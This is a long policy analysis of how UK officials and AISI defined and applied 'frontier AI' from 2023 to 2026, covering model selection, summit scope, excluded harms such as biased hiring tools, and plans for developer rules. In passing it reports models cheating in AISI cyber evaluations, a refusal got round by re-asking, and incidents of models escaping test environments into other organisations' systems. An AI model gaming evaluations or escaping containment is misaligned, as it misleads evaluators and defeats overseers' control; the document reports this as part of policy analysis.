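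If only the leading models count as frontier AI, a capability leaves the category just as it becomes hardest to control. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the best models at cyber tasks in February 2026. By June the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was about as good at short tasks, but it was not at the frontier because better closed models had appeared. It was also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of the two Claude models compared, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, and AISI got round this by asking again.

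A defender of the narrow class can reply that it is useful because open models lag behind the leading ones. If testers study the leading model in February, they know roughly what anyone will be able to download between June and September, and hospitals and banks have that long to repair their systems. AISI makes this argument when it describes the gap as preparation time. This is a good reason to test the leading models first, but it holds only if people act on the warning and someone also checks the open models when they are released, as AISI did here with models that the official definition would probably exclude.

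### How AISI chooses what to test

AISI needed a working rule for selecting models before anyone had agreed on a margin or a set of tests. Its founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), called the terms "advanced AI" and "frontier AI" "contested" and defined them jointly as the cutting edge of the technology. The institute's scope included highly capable general-purpose models and narrow systems with a high potential for harm, which the definition of frontier AI leaves out.

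In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024) said it could not test every released model. It chose models by estimating the risk that they had harmful capabilities, using training compute and expected accessibility as inputs. Accessibility is not part of the official definition, but it is sensible to consider, because a dangerous model is a more urgent problem if millions of people can use it than if it stays inside a laboratory.

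By October the rule's wording was closer to the definition. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* reports a focus on systems "likely to match or surpass" the state of the art on general-purpose capabilities. The word "likely" matters because AISI must often pick a model before it has any results for it. AISI suggested using compute as a proxy for capability, but conceded that this was imperfect and could miss other risky systems.

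Epoch AI's figures show that models trained with very different amounts of compute can score almost the same on the index. Epoch estimates that xAI trained Grok 4, released in July 2025, with 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, though it labels the estimate speculative. Its estimate for DeepSeek-V3.2, released that December, is 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, less than a hundredth as much. Grok 4 scores 147.1 on the index and DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 146.6. Someone selecting models by compute alone would have tested Grok 4 and ignored DeepSeek-V3.2.

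Which systems AISI tests also depends on permission. When AISI began, the companies had promised it access, but it had no legal power to demand it. It can test an open-weight model without asking anybody and a released closed model as any customer would, but it needs the developer's agreement to test a model before release. If a leading developer refused, its newest model would still be frontier AI under the definition, but AISI would have no results for it.

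AISI has never settled on one term. In February 2024 it used "advanced AI" for both general-purpose models and dangerous narrow ones, a wider meaning than "frontier AI". Officials did not keep to this useful distinction. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) variously describes the report's subject as "the most advanced AI systems", "leading AI models" and "frontier AI systems".

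The Trends Report covers research on more than 30 systems. It concentrates on large language models released between 2022 and October 2025 that represented the frontier and were the most likely to be used in high-stakes settings. Since no model from 2022 was still near the top in late 2025, AISI must have judged each model against its rivals at the time of release. On this reading, a model remains frontier AI after newer models overtake it. That suits a study of trends but would suit a regulator less well, because GPT-4 would always count as frontier AI.

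Readers cannot check which models AISI counted, because the report does not name them. AISI wanted to describe general progress without ranking companies. The report's glossary explains "fine-tuning" and "jailbreaking" but has no entry for "frontier". Many of its charts have a line through the best result so far on each set of tasks, and in practice that line is the report's frontier. Cyber tasks, biology and software have separate lines, and different models may be on each.

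AISI made this idea explicit in its July 2026 study of open-weight models, which refers to a "closed cyber frontier" and calls Claude Sonnet 4.5 a "sub-cyber-frontier" model. The official definition has a single frontier for general ability. A separate frontier for each subject is more informative to someone worried about cyberattacks. It would also make the fine-tuned biology model easier to classify, since the model could be at the biology frontier even if it were weak in other subjects.

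Most of the models that the AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested by name since then are the expected ones. *Updates on AISI's work* lists evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. It also lists two studies from October 2026 on specialised biological tools. One tested whether removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models could make them safer. It did, but fine-tuning might undo the effect. Protein models are not frontier AI, just as AlphaFold was not in 2023, so the title of AISI's best-known report describes only part of the institute's work.

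### Where testing supplies the missing measure

The definition calls for comparisons without explaining how to make them, but testing can settle many of them. For example, AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on the short cyber tasks at all four levels of difficulty, which gave "match" a precise meaning for that subject. AISI decides in stages how closely to examine a model. It begins with automated tests that take a few days. If the model shows a worrying improvement on the previous best, specialists spend a week or two on it, and a large jump can lead to several more weeks of work.

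Some of AISI's tests measure models' ability against people's, which a ranking of models cannot do. On its open-ended biology questions, experts with doctorates scored 38 per cent. Models first beat them in 2024 and had exceeded their score by as much as 60 per cent by 2025. An official would need this kind of result to deal with GPT-4 in 2026, or with an open-weight model six months behind the leaders, because it shows what the model can do regardless of its rank and does not change when better models appear.

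General ability is harder to measure. AISI concentrates on security, and its cyber results are no basis for judging a model's ability in, say, translation or law. Even within cyber, performance varies so much between skills that a poor result in one is little guide to the others. Epoch AI's index is closer to the general measure that the definition relies on, but it measures language models, and Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its field.

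Results also depend on how hard the tester tries. In late 2024 the best software agents, which combine a model with tools and instructions, had a success rate almost 40 per cent higher than the best model with minimal help. AISI raised one model's cyber score by nearly ten percentage points by improving the software around it. In 2026 it reported that giving agents more computing power during a test changed both their measured ability and the apparent speed of progress at the frontier. It also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Two testers could therefore follow their own methods correctly and still disagree about whether a model had reached the frontier.

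Testing cannot settle how far a model may fall below the leader and still count as frontier AI, because that is a policy decision. In October 2024 AISI was working on "capability thresholds" that would mark the abilities likely to cause severe harm and trigger precautions. These would measure danger, which officials had removed from the definition a year earlier, rather than a model's distance from the leader. AISI also keeps the details of its high-risk tests secret so that nobody can misuse them or train a model to pass. A developer therefore could not run those tests to find out whether its next model would be frontier AI, and AISI's published accounts give no qualifying score.

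## Which systems and harms the framing left out

AISI chose its models within limits the government had already set. In the autumn of 2023, officials decided which kinds of AI and harm the Bletchley summit would cover, and showed the choice of systems in a four-box diagram.

### The scope diagram

The UK government printed the diagram in its October discussion paper. Two boxes are inside the summit's scope and two are outside.

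| | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| General models | Frontier AI, such as cutting-edge large language models | Sub-frontier foundation models |
| Narrow systems | Narrow AI with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering | Low-risk narrow systems |

Officials counted a narrow AI system as in scope if it had dangerous capabilities, even if it was not the best of its kind. They left out foundation models less capable than the leading ones, whatever those models could do. Llama 2 with extra training in biology, for example, would be too general to be narrow AI and probably too weak to be frontier AI, so it would be out of scope however dangerous it became. This gap may have mattered little in 2023, but it matters more as models behind the leading ones become more capable.

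In its introduction to the summit, the UK government said it was including some narrow AI because officials could not know "how narrow or general the riskiest AI systems of the future will be", and because general models might use narrow ones as tools. But officials wrote that they sometimes used "narrow AI systems" to refer to the risks of AI "in use cases", which confuses a narrow system with a narrow use of a general one. For example, a bank's chatbot may answer only questions about loans even though it runs on a general model that can also write poetry.

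The discussion paper then set powerful narrow systems aside because of its "limited focus", so one of the two categories in scope got no assessment of its own. In the section on biological weapons, however, the UK government noted that narrow protein-design tools such as RFDiffusion could already produce new proteins with simple functions, and that many were open-source, which made safeguards difficult. It also warned that frontier AI could operate such tools and make them easier to use. The paper excluded AlphaFold on one page, for example, but on another discussed AlphaFold 2 as a tool that frontier AI might use.

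### The drug-discovery experiment

Anderljung and colleagues had also excluded narrow models, even dangerous ones such as the drug-discovery system that proposed about 40,000 toxic molecules. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes how the experiment came about. An arms control conference in Switzerland had invited a drug company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to speak about how people might misuse drug-discovery AI. The company's researchers had never thought about it. To prepare, they took a program that searches for possible medicines and changed it to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. The program produced its candidates within hours. One was a nerve agent that can kill a person with a few salt-sized grains, and some of the new molecules appeared to be even more toxic.

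Nobody made any of these molecules. A computer predicted their toxicity, so the figure of 40,000 counts candidates rather than confirmed poisons. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computer methods for designing cancer drugs, concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect a program built for medicine, but did not show that these particular molecules were toxic.

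Even the narrower conclusion shows that a system can be dangerous without being general. The program is also hard to place in the scope diagram. Before the experiment, most people would have called it a low-risk narrow system, which the summit left out. Afterwards it was narrow AI with dangerous capabilities, which the summit included, although the researchers had reversed only one of its functions. To sort narrow systems reliably, officials would have to consider what each could do after a small change, and many useful chemistry programs might then count as dangerous.

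Generality is still some guide to danger, because finding a poison is only one step towards using it. The researchers were professionals who knew how to change the program and interpret its results. An untrained person would need help with much else, and a general model can offer help on many subjects in plain language. The UK government reported in the discussion paper that frontier models had some ability to design laboratory experiments and work out why they had failed, though studies had not yet shown whether the models added anything to a web search. A narrow program may therefore increase the harm an expert can do, while a general model may let more people do harm. Bristows' *The AI Safety Summit and Frontier AI*, a law firm's commentary, points out that general models also spread further because many firms build products on them.

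The drug researchers proposed precautions that do not depend on how a system ranks against other AI. They suggested that scientists share such models through a controlled online service, that universities improve ethical training, and that researchers have a hotline for reporting anyone developing toxic molecules for non-medical purposes. They also pointed out that many companies make chemicals to order, with few checks to stop them from making a new poison. A check on these orders would work whether the customer had used a narrow program, a chatbot or a textbook. The government later gave "highly capable narrow AI" its own category when it discussed rules for developers.

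### The choice of harms

In the summit introduction, the UK government described AI safety broadly, as preventing and reducing harms from AI, including physical, psychological and economic harms, at any scale from an individual to the whole world. It then chose two categories of risk for the summit. The first was misuse, in which a bad actor uses AI for something like a biological attack or a cyberattack, and the second was loss of control, in which advanced systems do not act in line with human values and intentions.

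The summit would not focus on misinformation, bias and discrimination, or mass automation. Officials accepted that AI could cause these harms, "both at the frontier and not", but thought other processes were better placed to deal with them. International work was under way at the OECD, the Council of Europe and elsewhere, and in Britain the white paper's plan to regulate AI by its use covered these harms.

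This was a reasonable way to plan a two-day meeting of about 100 people. Officials did not make the stronger argument for it, which is that "frontier AI" is a poor category for dealing with bias because a model does not have to be among the best in the world to treat people unfairly. Rules against discrimination that applied only to frontier models would miss most of the software that sorts job applicants or borrowers.

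The boundary between the chosen harms and the others was less clear than the introduction suggested. The UK government grouped the risks in its discussion paper as misuse, loss of control and "societal harms", which covered false information, jobs and bias. But false information also came up under misuse, because people can spread it deliberately. A false story about a vaccine is misuse, and within the summit's focus, if a propagandist asks a chatbot for it, but a societal harm outside that focus if the chatbot makes it up by mistake, though it may do readers just as much damage.

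Officials also wrote in the discussion paper that discrimination by a model "can be seen as a kind of alignment problem", because the system behaves in a way its developers did not intend. By that reasoning, a biased model fits the introduction's description of loss of control. The paper's section on loss of control gives examples of misaligned systems that were already causing harm, including algorithms that recommend extremist content and medical algorithms that misdiagnosed American patients. Such algorithms can do harm even when they are far less advanced than frontier AI.

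Officials could write about societal harms under the heading of "frontier AI", but the heading limited them mainly to the most advanced models. For example, they described how a frontier model might absorb prejudice from its training data, but a simpler program that rejects job applicants unfairly was outside the paper's subject.

### The wording of the Bletchley Declaration

On 1 November, 28 countries and the European Union agreed a broader text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The Declaration included in the frontier "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm", whereas the British diagram had placed dangerous narrow AI beside frontier AI.

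The sentence then requires capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, but it is unclear whether this applies to narrow systems as well as general ones. If it does, someone has to decide what to compare them with. A program that designs proteins cannot match a chatbot at conversation, so it makes sense to compare it with other protein programs. If the requirement applies only to general systems, any "relevant" narrow system that could cause harm counts as frontier AI, however primitive it is.

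The Declaration also covers more harms than the summit's introduction. It mentions AI in housing, employment, education, health and justice, and says governments need to address issues including fairness, bias mitigation, privacy and human rights. The countries affirmed "the necessity and urgency of addressing them". Jack Stilgoe, who had accused the government of letting industry set the agenda, was "pleasantly surprised" by this breadth, according to The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks*.

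The countries promised less on these broader issues than on frontier AI, and mostly welcomed work that other bodies were already doing. The Declaration's two-part agenda, which covers building shared evidence and developing national policies, is for "addressing frontier AI risk". As Stilgoe said, the text was broader than he had expected, but its new commitments were still mainly about frontier AI.

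### A biased hiring tool

One harm the framing left out was discrimination in recruitment. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) lists recruitment, with credit scoring and predictive policing, among the areas where biased language models might entrench discrimination.

Suppose a British retailer buys a tool that scores job applications. A small software company made the tool by fine-tuning an open-weight model, well behind the leading ones, on the retailer's past hiring decisions. The retailer's managers had favoured men, so the tool gives women lower scores. The company removed names and sex from the applications, but the tool still responds to clues such as a career break or membership of a women's football team. The UK government warned in the discussion paper that removing such attributes had generally failed because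 models can infer them from other details.

The underlying model is a sub-frontier foundation model, and the tool is a narrow system with no obvious use as a weapon, so both were outside the summit's scope. If the software company had used GPT-4, the underlying model would have been frontier AI, but the harm would still have been bias, which officials had assigned to other processes.

In Great Britain the main law is the Equality Act 2010, which applies to how an employer chooses staff, whether a manager or a program scores applicants. A rejected applicant can take the employer to an employment tribunal. If the scoring puts women at a particular disadvantage, the employer has to show that it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. The Equality and Human Rights Commission can investigate the employer, and so can the Information Commissioner's Office, because data protection law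 requires organisations to process personal data fairly.

A law and two regulators cover this harm, which supports the government's view that the summit did not need to address it. But the harm is hard to discover. An applicant sees only her own rejection, and may not know that a program scored her or how it scored male applicants. No British regulator has to approve the tool before it goes on sale, so ten employers could buy it before anyone brings a case against one of them.

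Testing the underlying model would probably not reveal the problem either, since the bias came from later fine-tuning. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), which draws on interviews with 16 experts, concludes that testing a model cannot by itself show whether the products built from it are safe in use. The institute recommended tests designed for particular uses and regulators, and new powers for regulators to scrutinise models and perhaps block unsafe releases.

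A regulator could run a simple test for sex bias by giving a hiring tool 1,000 pairs of applications that are identical except that one mentions a men's football team and the other a women's. If the tool shortlists 300 of the first group and 210 of the second, applications mentioning the women's team succeed only 70 per cent as often. The regulator does not need to know how the underlying model compares with its rivals to run this test.

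### The objection from the Ada Lovelace Institute

On 7 September 2023, the day the Taskforce took its new name, Davies and Birtwistle (2023), in *Seizing the ‘AI moment’*, made the case for a broader approach on behalf of the Ada Lovelace Institute. They divided AI harms into four groups:

- accidents, including discrimination in sifting job applications
- misuse
- harms from making AI, such as poor labour practices and environmental damage
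- structural harms, such as the concentration of economic power

The summit's two categories cover misuse and some accidents but largely leave out the other groups.

Davies and Birtwistle argued that risk depends closely on where and how people use a system, and does not simply rise with the system's capability. The Lords committee's report mentions an extreme example, the Post Office Horizon scandal, in which the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of its branch managers on the evidence of faulty accounting software. Horizon, which was not AI, did so much harm because the Post Office trusted it and had the power to prosecute.

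They also feared that defining safety by extreme risks would in practice exclude every existing AI system, but the definition that officials published later that month included the leading models already in use. Their warning about excluded harms was more accurate. Birtwistle later complained, as Tech Monitor reported, that the summit's remit had narrowed to focus "solely" on frontier AI, despite considerable evidence of harms such as discrimination in recruitment and public services. "Solely" was a slight exaggeration, because some narrow AI was still in scope. In The Star's *Cutting-edge AI raises fears about risks to humanity* (2023), Francine Bennett, the institute's interim director, more mildly called the focus "a bit too narrow" and worried that people would forget the algorithms already in everyday life.

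A group that included the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, an American research body, linked this narrowness to the choice of experts. In CDT's *Civil Society Communique* (2023), they warned that treating a small part of the AI industry as the main authority could lead to "regulatory mechanisms not fit for purpose". In the case of the hiring tool, the developers of leading models can advise on how to test them, but they may know little about how a retailer chooses its staff.

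The government could take a broader approach without abandoning its frontier work. Davies and Birtwistle welcomed investment in understanding the most advanced systems and wrote that the choice "need not be a zero-sum game". They expected that measures such as testing before release and clearer responsibility for companies would help with many kinds of risk. But the government has limited attention and money, so it could still neglect one kind of harm while working on another.

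### The Lords committee and the government's reply

In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee concluded that the government had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". The committee was at least as worried about missed economic opportunities as about neglected risks, though people often group its criticism with the Ada Lovelace Institute's. It wanted more computing power, better skills and more support for university spinouts, as well as "a more deliberate focus on near-term risks". It praised the summit and supported the government's overall approach.

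The committee also recommended that AISI develop ways to identify and reduce societal risks, and that the government appoint ethicists and social scientists among its advisers. The institute, which the government had set up to study the most advanced AI, would then have worked on bias too.

The government replied that its frontier work added to other policies without replacing them. In its introduction to the summit, it called the event "complementary and not duplicative" and said that it did not mean to minimise the wider risks. Donelan (2023) made the same argument about AISI in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to the Lords committee on 2 November, writing that the institute was not a regulator and would complement the white paper's approach. She also suggested that it might develop techniques for finding bias in training data, so at that stage she did not see bias as wholly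 outside its work.

Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the government's work was still balanced despite the change in public rhetoric. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, accepted in his evidence that the "tone" had moved between innovation and risk. Ian Hogarth defended the order of priorities, telling the committee that national security problems had "a certain urgency" and should come before opportunities.

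### Budgets, regulators and later law

Some evidence suggests that the government's attention shifted. According to the committee's timeline, in July 2023 the government disbanded the AI Council, which had advised on the growth and adoption of AI. In September it disbanded the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government unit for the responsible use of data and AI. Camrose told the committee that the government had wanted more agility and had not lost interest in responsible innovation. The timing fits the critics' account but does not prove it.

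AISI had £100 million for 2023–24 and 2024–25, which is 250 times the £400,000 value of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's Fairness Innovation Challenge, but this compares a whole organisation with a single competition. About 87 per cent of AISI's £35.5 million budget for 2023–24 was for capital spending, which left less than £5 million for costs such as salaries. The committee also noted that the government was funding university research programmes and a scheme to help businesses adopt AI. A fair comparison would include what equality, data protection and financial regulators spend on AI from their ordinary budgets.

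These figures also don't show that frontier safety took money from work on bias. Ministers had intended the Taskforce's first £100 million mainly for British AI capability and public services, and DSIT kept responsibility for those aims when the Taskforce became AISI. Safety research therefore seems to have displaced AI adoption more clearly than any work against discrimination. This supports the committee's complaint about lost opportunities more than it supports the Ada Lovelace Institute's complaint about present harms.

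The government's reply is weaker on the regulators, because the division of labour works only if they can do their share. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee found that the government was relying on sector regulators but "being too slow to give them the tools". The committee called for some of them to have powers to investigate and punish. Adriano Koshiyama, chief executive of the audit firm Holistic AI, told the committee that many older AI systems had well-known bias problems and were still widely used. A few days after the report, the government announced £10 million to improve regulators' skills and tools for AI. Many regulators had to share this money, which was a tenth of AISI's two-year budget.

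Sam Cannicott, a DSIT official, had told the committee that AISI would examine "societal harms" and engage professional ethicists. In February 2025, however, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias. AISI still studied some wider effects of AI, such as its power to change political opinions, but dealing with a case like the hiring tool was now left almost entirely to the regulators.

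Parliament's later legislation is mixed evidence. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations leave more decisions entirely to software, as long as they tell the people affected and let them challenge the result and ask for a human to intervene. Arnav Joshi, a lawyer, had warned the Lords committee that an earlier data bill would weaken people's rights to contest AI decisions. The new Act relaxed a restriction that might have led employers to involve a person before a hiring tool rejected an applicant.

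The same Act made it a crime in England and Wales to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent. Davies and Birtwistle had cited such images as a harm that falls overwhelmingly on women and that policymakers might overlook. People can make them with image generators that the official definition of frontier AI excludes. Parliament acted against this harm by banning the conduct, so it did not have to decide how advanced the software was.

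## Turning the definition into rules for developers

When it was introduced in autumn 2023, the official definition of frontier AI imposed no duties. Over the following months, British officials used it to choose which companies to ask for voluntary commitments, and then to outline binding rules. The EU and California have since imposed duties on developers of the most powerful models, but their criteria are quite different from the British definition. Britain had passed no such law by December 2026.

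### A menu for a few companies

Michelle Donelan wrote to seven AI companies before the Bletchley summit and asked them to publish their safety policies, which all seven did. To help people judge the results, officials published a companion paper on 27 October 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). They wrote it for "a very small number of AI organisations at the cutting edge", and used the summit's definition of frontier AI to say which organisations they meant. The paper lists nine things that such a developer might do:

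- decide in advance what precautions a more capable model will need ("responsible capability scaling")
- test its models, and let outsiders test them
- share information about its models with governments, users and other companies
- protect its models, especially their weights, from theft
- give outsiders a way to report flaws
- mark AI-generated material, for example with watermarks
- do research on the risks of AI
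- prevent and monitor misuse
- check its training data and remove material likely to make a model dangerous

Leading companies had already promised six of these in July 2023. Officials added capability scaling, the monitoring of misuse and the checks on data.

Responsible capability scaling is the most demanding of the nine processes. The developer states how much risk it will accept, links each level of risk to specific tests, and commits to precautions at each level. If the precautions are not ready in time, it pauses. Officials wanted the tests to be precise enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached a threshold. They also suggested setting some thresholds deliberately low, because a model's abilities can grow a lot between tests.

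Suppose a company decides that a model needs much stronger protection against misuse if it can complete 60 per cent of a set of difficult cyberattacks. A single training run might raise the score from 40 to 70 per cent, so the company sets an earlier threshold of 30 per cent and starts work on the protection when a model reaches it. If a later model scores 65 per cent before the work is finished, the company delays the release.

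Under this scheme, a model's rank determines whether its developer should set thresholds, but the thresholds themselves are based on danger. This is sensible as long as only the leading models are dangerous. A year later, a rival's model might score 65 per cent on the same cyberattacks when that score no longer put it near the top. Its developer might then not be expected to set thresholds, because officials wrote that capability scaling was "not designed for lower capability or non-frontier AI systems". They did not want to burden companies whose models carried less risk, and they assumed that less capable models were less risky.

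The government did not require companies to do any of this. Officials called the paper a "potential menu", warned that some of the ideas might be unworkable, and left each company to decide which applied to it.

### A new name for the category

In February 2024 the UK government responded to the consultation on its white paper. Officials had by then stopped using "frontier AI" as the name of the class they might regulate. The glossary recalls how they had defined it for the summit, then explains that the response focuses on developers of "highly capable general-purpose AI". This is one of three types of advanced AI that officials distinguished:

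| Type | Definition | Must it match the most advanced models? |
|---|---|---|
| Highly capable general-purpose AI | Foundation models that can do a wide variety of tasks | Yes |
| Highly capable narrow AI | Foundation models that do a narrow set of tasks, usually in one field such as biology | Yes |
| Agentic AI | Systems that can competently complete long tasks with many steps, using tools such as the internet | No |

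The first type is what the summit called frontier AI, and officials did not explain why they renamed it. The new name is clearer about generality and avoids the frontier metaphor. However, "highly capable" sounds like a fixed standard, although the definition still required a model to match the best models of its day.

Officials also put "foundation models" back into the definition, having removed the term the previous September. Later in the same response, they warned that highly capable systems might in future be built on some other technology. The first definition would exclude such systems.

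The response gives highly capable narrow AI its own category, which the discussion paper had not done. But it selects narrow systems by how capable they are compared with other models, whereas the summit's organisers had selected them by danger. The category might therefore include the world's best weather-forecasting model, which few people consider dangerous, and exclude a mediocre program for designing toxins. The phrase "narrow foundation model" is also awkward, because the response's glossary describes foundation models as adaptable to a wide range of tasks, though a protein model that biologists can adapt to many kinds of research perhaps fits both descriptions.

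Officials proposed no new duties for developers of narrow AI. They thought an existing regulator was more likely to be able to handle a narrow system, and planned to gather evidence on whether such systems needed different treatment.

Agentic AI overlaps with the other types, since a developer can turn a general-purpose model into an agent by giving it tools and a goal. In its response, the government expected duties on the developers of general-purpose models to help with the risks of autonomous systems. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. The duties would cover these incidents, because the developers were testing their own models, but not a firm that built an unsafe agent on a model much less capable than the leading ones.

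### Why put duties on developers

The white paper had called specific measures on foundation models premature. Eleven months later, the UK government still wanted to regulate "the large majority of AI systems" by their use, but it now argued for treating the most capable general models differently.

Part of the case for rules on developers is that a bank, a hospital and a school may all use the same faulty model. Officials added that many regulators struggle to enforce existing rules against the people who design and train the most powerful models. The organisations that use a model have most of the legal duties, but they may be unable to find or fix its faults.

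The response illustrates this with an invented accountancy firm, Count Your Pennies Ltd, which buys a recruitment tool from a British software company. The tool is built on a foreign developer's powerful foundation model, which the developer trained on biased employment data. The tool rejects a well-qualified candidate, Ms Smith, who brings a discrimination claim. The law would commonly hold the accountancy firm liable and, in limited circumstances, the software company. Equality law would be hard to use against the developer, even though the developer was best placed to prevent the harm. Officials worried that this gives developers too little reason to fix their models and makes other businesses afraid to use them.

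Discrimination was one of the harms that officials had kept out of the summit's focus three months earlier, but they included action against "unfair bias" among the duties they might place on developers, along with transparency about training data, risk management and rules on corporate governance. A law about frontier developers could therefore do more than guard against catastrophes. But it would help Ms Smith only if the model behind the tool was among the most capable in the world. If the software company had used an older model to save money, she would have suffered the same discrimination and the model's developer would have had no new duty.

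### Two proxies and no number

The UK government accepted that it is hard to predict which systems are capable enough to be dangerous. It proposed "dynamic thresholds", which officials could change quickly as AI developed. The first thresholds might be based on forecasts of a model's capabilities, with training compute and "capability benchmarking" as proxies. Capability benchmarking meant tests in areas where officials thought high capability would bring high risk. Officials wrote that the two proxies together could predict capabilities "reasonably well" for the time being, but they gave no figure for either.

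A benchmark shows more than compute about what a model can do, but nobody can run it until the model exists. A regulator could therefore use the proxies in turn. A developer would notify the regulator when planning a very large training run. The regulator would then forecast the model's abilities from earlier models. Tests on the finished model would show whether the full set of duties should apply.

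Officials asked what a "compound threshold" would look like. If the rules applied only to models that met both a compute threshold and a benchmark threshold, a model trained with as little compute as DeepSeek-V3.2 could escape them however well it did on the benchmark. If meeting either threshold were enough, the rules would cover that model, but the regulator would also have to check the abilities of models from small developers who had never come near the compute threshold.

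The proposal also mixes two ideas of what makes a model worth regulating. The definition is based on how a model ranks against others, while the benchmarks would measure its ability in risky subjects. If Parliament had put such thresholds into law, they would have determined which developers had duties, and the 2023 definition would have mattered little.

The government was in no hurry to legislate. It would consider binding rules only if several conditions held:

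- existing safeguards were no longer adequate, and existing legal powers could not deal with the risks
- it was not confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively
- it had found targeted measures that would significantly reduce the risks without unduly harming innovation and competition

This caution is reasonable, since a badly designed rule could go out of date before it did any good. But a government that depends on companies for access to their models will struggle to tell whether the companies' voluntary measures are working. Officials acknowledged that commercial incentives might not match the public good. They also expected voluntary agreements to become much harder to manage if more firms built highly capable systems, as more firms since have.

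In its summary *UK government sets out approach to AI regulation*, the law firm Cooley expected the government to report on its plans for these developers by the end of 2024, but the Conservatives lost office that July.

### The promises made in Seoul

"Frontier AI" remained the preferred term for international agreements. On 21 May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) at a summit they hosted jointly. The commitments define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that can do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This is nearly the same definition that the Bletchley papers used.

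The commitments add the words "or systems", which cover a model together with the tools and software around it. The earlier wording left it unclear whether such combinations were included. The commitments also drop the awkward "today's" before "most advanced models", but they still do not give a date for the comparison.

Sixteen companies signed at the summit. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* names thirteen of them: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States; Cohere and Mistral AI; G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the Middle East; and Naver, Samsung and Zhipu.ai from Asia. The others were Meta, Inflection AI and xAI. The government had added more companies to the list by February 2025.

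The signatories promised to publish frameworks setting out how they would assess their models' risks and which risks they considered intolerable. The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that, in the most extreme circumstances, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below their thresholds. The thresholds were not due until the next summit, in France in 2025.

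A company could sign the commitments without being a frontier developer. In May 2024, few people would have ranked the models of IBM or Samsung, both signatories, alongside GPT-4. Because the commitments apply only to frontier models, a signatory whose best model was well behind the leaders had promised very little until it caught up. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were not among the original sixteen signatories, although by mid-2026 each had a model about as good as GPT-5.

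### Labour's promise and what became of it

Labour won the July 2024 general election with a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the "handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the King's Speech that month, which sets out a government's plans for the coming session of Parliament, ministers said they would seek suitable legislation to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models" (quoted in Bond, *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*).

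Neither text uses "frontier" or "general-purpose". Read literally, both could cover an exceptionally powerful narrow model, which the 2023 definition excludes. The phrase "working to develop" could also apply to a company that has not finished its first model, so duties might begin before training ends. Ministers never published a bill, so they never had to settle these questions.

*The upcoming King’s Speech* (2026), an opinion article published in Computer Weekly in March 2026, reported that neither a draft bill due at the end of 2024 nor a consultation due in late 2025 had appeared. In December 2025 the technology minister told MPs that she did not expect an overarching AI bill in the next session and instead expected more specific laws on emerging problems, according to Hersey's *UK govt more focused on specific legislation than an AI bill* (2025). The King's Speech of May 2026 did not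 mention an AI bill, according to IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*.

Meanwhile, ministers returned to the reasoning of the white paper. In a January 2026 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, wrote that the rules for almost all AI systems should apply "at the point of use". This does not rule out special rules for the rest, and the Conservative government had said much the same when it proposed such rules. But Narayan declined to speculate about future legislation.

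Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Prime Minister in July 2026. When peers asked about AI legislation that month, a minister pointed them to a planned "regulation for growth Bill" and the work of AISI (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A government update in September listed no frontier AI bill.

The government's tone became more urgent in the autumn, after the incidents with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. On 12 October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The government planned to do this mainly through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that ministers wanted to amend the bill to cover "loss-of-control" risks and the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. It added that the success of compulsory reporting would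 depend partly on what counts as "frontier", a question officials had been trying to answer since September 2023.

The bill mostly regulates the possible victims of an attack. It would impose stricter security rules on hospitals, energy suppliers, water companies, data centres and firms that manage other organisations' IT. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that Narayan's announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She noted that even the duty to report incidents was only under consideration and might apply to the operators of essential services rather than the AI companies.

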